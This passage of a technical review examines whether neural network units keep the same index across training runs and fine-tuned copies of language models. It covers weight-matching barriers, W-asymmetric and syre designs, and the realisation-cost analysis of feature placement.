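Further training did not remove the difference. In five pairs that Mutlu trained for longer, it was 0.153 after 10,000 steps and 0.190 after 50,000, when the accuracies were only 0.18 points apart. The difference was 0.162 at matched accuracy when both early tasks used all ten digits, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other. With LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of setting them to zero, it was 0.115, compared with 0.155 for ReLU at the same learning rate, though again with only five pairs. New linear classifiers trained on the two networks' activations did about equally well when they had 500 examples per digit, so neither network had lost information about the digits.

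Matched accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee matched activations, but these measurements don't show whether individual units changed. CKA ignores a unit's index, and it can fall below 1 even when every unit still represents the same feature and only its scale has changed. Task order may also not be the cause of the difference. Given the results of Kwok and colleagues, almost any early difference might have made the networks diverge. Pairs with the same task order and one altered weight would be a useful control.

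### Fine-tuned copies of one model

Fine-tuned models are a common case of shared early training, because each starts from a fully trained network. Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the architecture of Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. Twelve were fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, including Llemma, which had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in Llama 2's original training. The tests detected all 69 related pairs. They would fail if someone shuffled a model's units after fine-tuning it, because shuffling removes the shared order.

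*Flash Interpretability* (2025) estimates how many neurons in Llama 3.1 8B keep the same function after instruction tuning, which a significant p-value doesn't show. It uses the model's output layer to find the token that each feed-forward neuron represents most strongly. In 75.4 per cent of cases, the neuron with the same index in the instruction-tuned version had the same top token. One of these, neuron 1,442 in layer 26, represents dogs. Holding it at a high value made the instruction-tuned model always name dogs as its favourite animal. A feature can therefore keep the same index across models fine-tuned from the same original.

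Other studies support the same conclusion. *H-Neurons* (2025) identified neurons that predict when an instruction-tuned model will make false statements. The same neurons also predicted false statements better than chance in the models before instruction tuning. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a specialised subject changed the pattern of active neurons only slightly in three model families.

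*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) seems to contradict this. It selects the 200 neurons that matter most for a task, such as refusing requests or naming capital cities, before and after instruction tuning. Only 17 to 58 neurons were in both selections, and the paper concludes that fine-tuning largely replaces individual neurons. That conclusion seems too strong. In the smaller of the two models, Llama-3.2-1B, over 80 per cent of the selected neurons were in the last three layers, which have about 25,000 neurons. Two random selections of 200 from those layers would share fewer than two neurons on average, but the actual selections shared 17 to 39. A neuron can also drop out of the top 200 because others have become more important, even if its responses haven't changed.

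However, fine-tuned copies don't always stay close to one another. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were far more stable than newly initialised ones, but the size of the difference depended on the task, and extra pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. They also cite a 2023 finding by Juneja and colleagues that fine-tuned copies of one language model can end up with a barrier between them.

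### Architectures that make units unequal

For independent runs to agree on an index, the architecture has to give unit 17 something that unit 18 lacks. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, did this by fixing some of each unit's incoming weights. In their W-asymmetric networks, the weight matrix of a layer is

W′ = M ⊙ W + (1 − M) ⊙ F,

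where ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The mask M has a one for each weight that training can change and a zero for each fixed weight. W contains the trainable weights and F the fixed ones. Each unit has its own row in M, with a different pattern of ones and zeros. Every run uses the same M and F, and only W starts from new random values.

Lim and colleagues proved that if the rows of M are all different and the fixed weights are zero, no reordering of the hidden units preserves the architecture. In practice they also needed large fixed weights, with a standard deviation of around 1, when the trainable weights had one of about 0.03. They tried a second design too, the σ-asymmetric network, which replaces the usual nonlinear function with one that mixes units through a fixed random matrix. The table shows the loss barrier at the midpoint between independent runs:

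| Network and data | Standard, no alignment | Standard, aligned by weight matching | σ-asymmetric, no alignment | W-asymmetric, no alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 0.188 | −0.006 | 0.117 | −0.012 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
| ResNet at 8 times the width, CIFAR-10 | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |

The W-asymmetric networks had lower barriers without alignment than standard networks had with it. But two trained asymmetric networks were often about as far apart in their weights as two standard ones, so the low barriers don't mean that the runs ended with nearly the same weights. Some asymmetric networks also took longer to train.

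Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, proposed a related scheme called syre, short for "symmetry removal". It adds a fixed random number to every weight and trains the network with the loss

L(θ + θ₀) + γ‖θ‖²,

where θ contains the trainable weights, θ₀ the fixed random numbers, and γ sets the strength of the weight decay. Instead of pulling the weights that the network actually uses, θ + θ₀, towards zero, weight decay now pulls them towards θ₀, which is different for each unit. A version for networks with continuous symmetries, such as rotations, also gives each weight a slightly different strength of decay.

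Syre was originally meant to help networks learn, not to fix the index. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and one is wasted. When Ziyin and colleagues started a perceptron with many identical units, ordinary training got stuck, but training with syre did not. They proved that even a tiny θ₀ removes the symmetry between units, though the strength of the effect depends on γ and the size of θ₀.

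### The cost of moving a feature to another unit

Bürgin and colleagues treat both schemes as cases of one formula, F + D ⊙ W, in which F and D are the same in every run. They define the realisation cost of a function for a given unit as the size of the smallest trainable weights with which that unit can compute the function on the inputs that actually occur. Training tends to find small weights, particularly with weight decay, so if one assignment of features to units has a much lower realisation cost than all the others, independent runs should tend to find it. This would make the neurons identifiable.

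Their simplest example has two units and four inputs. The inputs contain only two independent signals, s and t, and always have the form (s, εs, t, εt), with ε between 0 and 1. Unit 1 has trainable weights for the first and fourth inputs, and unit 2 for the second and third. All other weights are zero. Unit 1 can pick up s with a weight of 1 on the first input, but to pick up t it needs a weight of 1/ε on the fourth. For unit 2 it is the other way round. The total cost, in squared weights, is:

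| ε | Unit 1 picks up s, unit 2 picks up t | Unit 1 picks up t, unit 2 picks up s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Impossible |
| 0.1 | 2 | 200 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

With ε = 0.1, training strongly favors assigning s to unit 1. With ε = 1, the masks still differ, so the architecture formally has no permutation symmetry, but the units can swap features without increasing the loss.

Real data often resemble the case of ε = 1. Neighbouring pixels are similar, and hidden-layer activations tend to vary in far fewer directions than there are units, so a unit that lacks one input can get the same information from others. Bürgin and colleagues proved that random masks have little effect on the costs if the variation in the data is spread evenly over many inputs. They checked this with two signals and 20 inputs, using masks but no fixed weights. Independent runs averaged well when each signal appeared in one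 input, but had a high barrier when each appeared in ten.

Large fixed weights are more effective than masks at keeping a feature at the same index. Suppose two units have one input each, with fixed weights of 0.5 and −0.5, and the task needs total weights of 0.6 and −0.4. The trainable weights must then be 0.1 each, which gives a squared-weight penalty of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If the units swap features, the trainable weights must be −0.9 and 1.1, and the penalty rises to 2.02. In general, when the fixed weights are much larger than the trainable ones, the penalty for a swap is roughly proportional to the squared distance between the two units' fixed weights, counting only the directions in which the inputs vary.

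If the inputs vary in few directions, some units will have nearly the same fixed weights along them and can swap cheaply. For a layer of m units and inputs that vary in k directions, Bürgin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the smallest distance that shrinks with m as m^(−2/k). They trained perceptrons with 64 units per layer and large fixed weights on artificial data, then averaged independent runs without alignment:

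| Directions in which inputs vary (k) | m^(−2/k) for 64 units | Loss of training accuracy at the midpoint (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 46.4 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 15.7 |
| 32 | 0.77 | 6.1 |

Each accuracy figure is an average over only two pairs of networks, but the trend is as predicted. The bound may also explain why Lim and colleagues couldn't break the symmetry by fixing the units' biases, since a bias is a single number and so separates units in only one direction.

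### The same-index test on asymmetric networks

Bürgin and colleagues also ran the same-index test on W-asymmetric perceptrons trained on MNIST and W-asymmetric ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. For each pair of independent runs, they compared the correlations between units paired in their original order, by the best one-to-one matching and in random orders. With masks alone, the original order was no better than a random one. As they increased the size of the fixed weights, the original order came close to the best matching, while random orders stayed well below it. Most features in networks with large fixed weights therefore seem to keep their index across independent runs.

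The σ-asymmetric perceptrons scored no better in their original order than in a random one, although Lim and colleagues had found somewhat lower barriers for that design. A lower barrier without alignment therefore does not by itself show that features keep their index.

Averaging without alignment otherwise gave similar results. It worked for W-asymmetric perceptrons with large fixed weights, and partly for ResNets. Perceptrons with masks alone had a high barrier, and alignment lowered the barriers of masked networks about as much as those of standard ones. Alignment also helped ResNets trained with syre, which suggests that some of their units had not kept their index.

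It is less clear how much of the agreement comes from learning, because the original order was close to the best matching at every stage of training. Two untrained networks with the same large fixed weights would already have similar units at each index, so their same-index score is the right baseline for judging what training adds.

Large fixed weights also restrict what a network can learn. If the trainable weights stay small in comparison, a ReLU network with one hidden layer remains close to a random feature model, in which the hidden units never change and training adjusts only the output weights. Bürgin and colleagues proved that such a network can't approximate certain functions well. Lim and colleagues had proved that W-asymmetric perceptrons with few enough fixed weights can approximate any function, but that result allows the width and the trainable weights to be as large as necessary.

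Bürgin and colleagues ran into this problem in practice when they applied the W-asymmetric design to a vision transformer. The model was hard to train when the fixed weights had a standard deviation of 2. With a standard deviation of 1, averaging independent runs worked better than it did for ordinary transformers, but the averaged network was still much less accurate than the originals. They suggest that masks designed around whole attention heads might work better, because fixing individual weights may leave the heads interchangeable.
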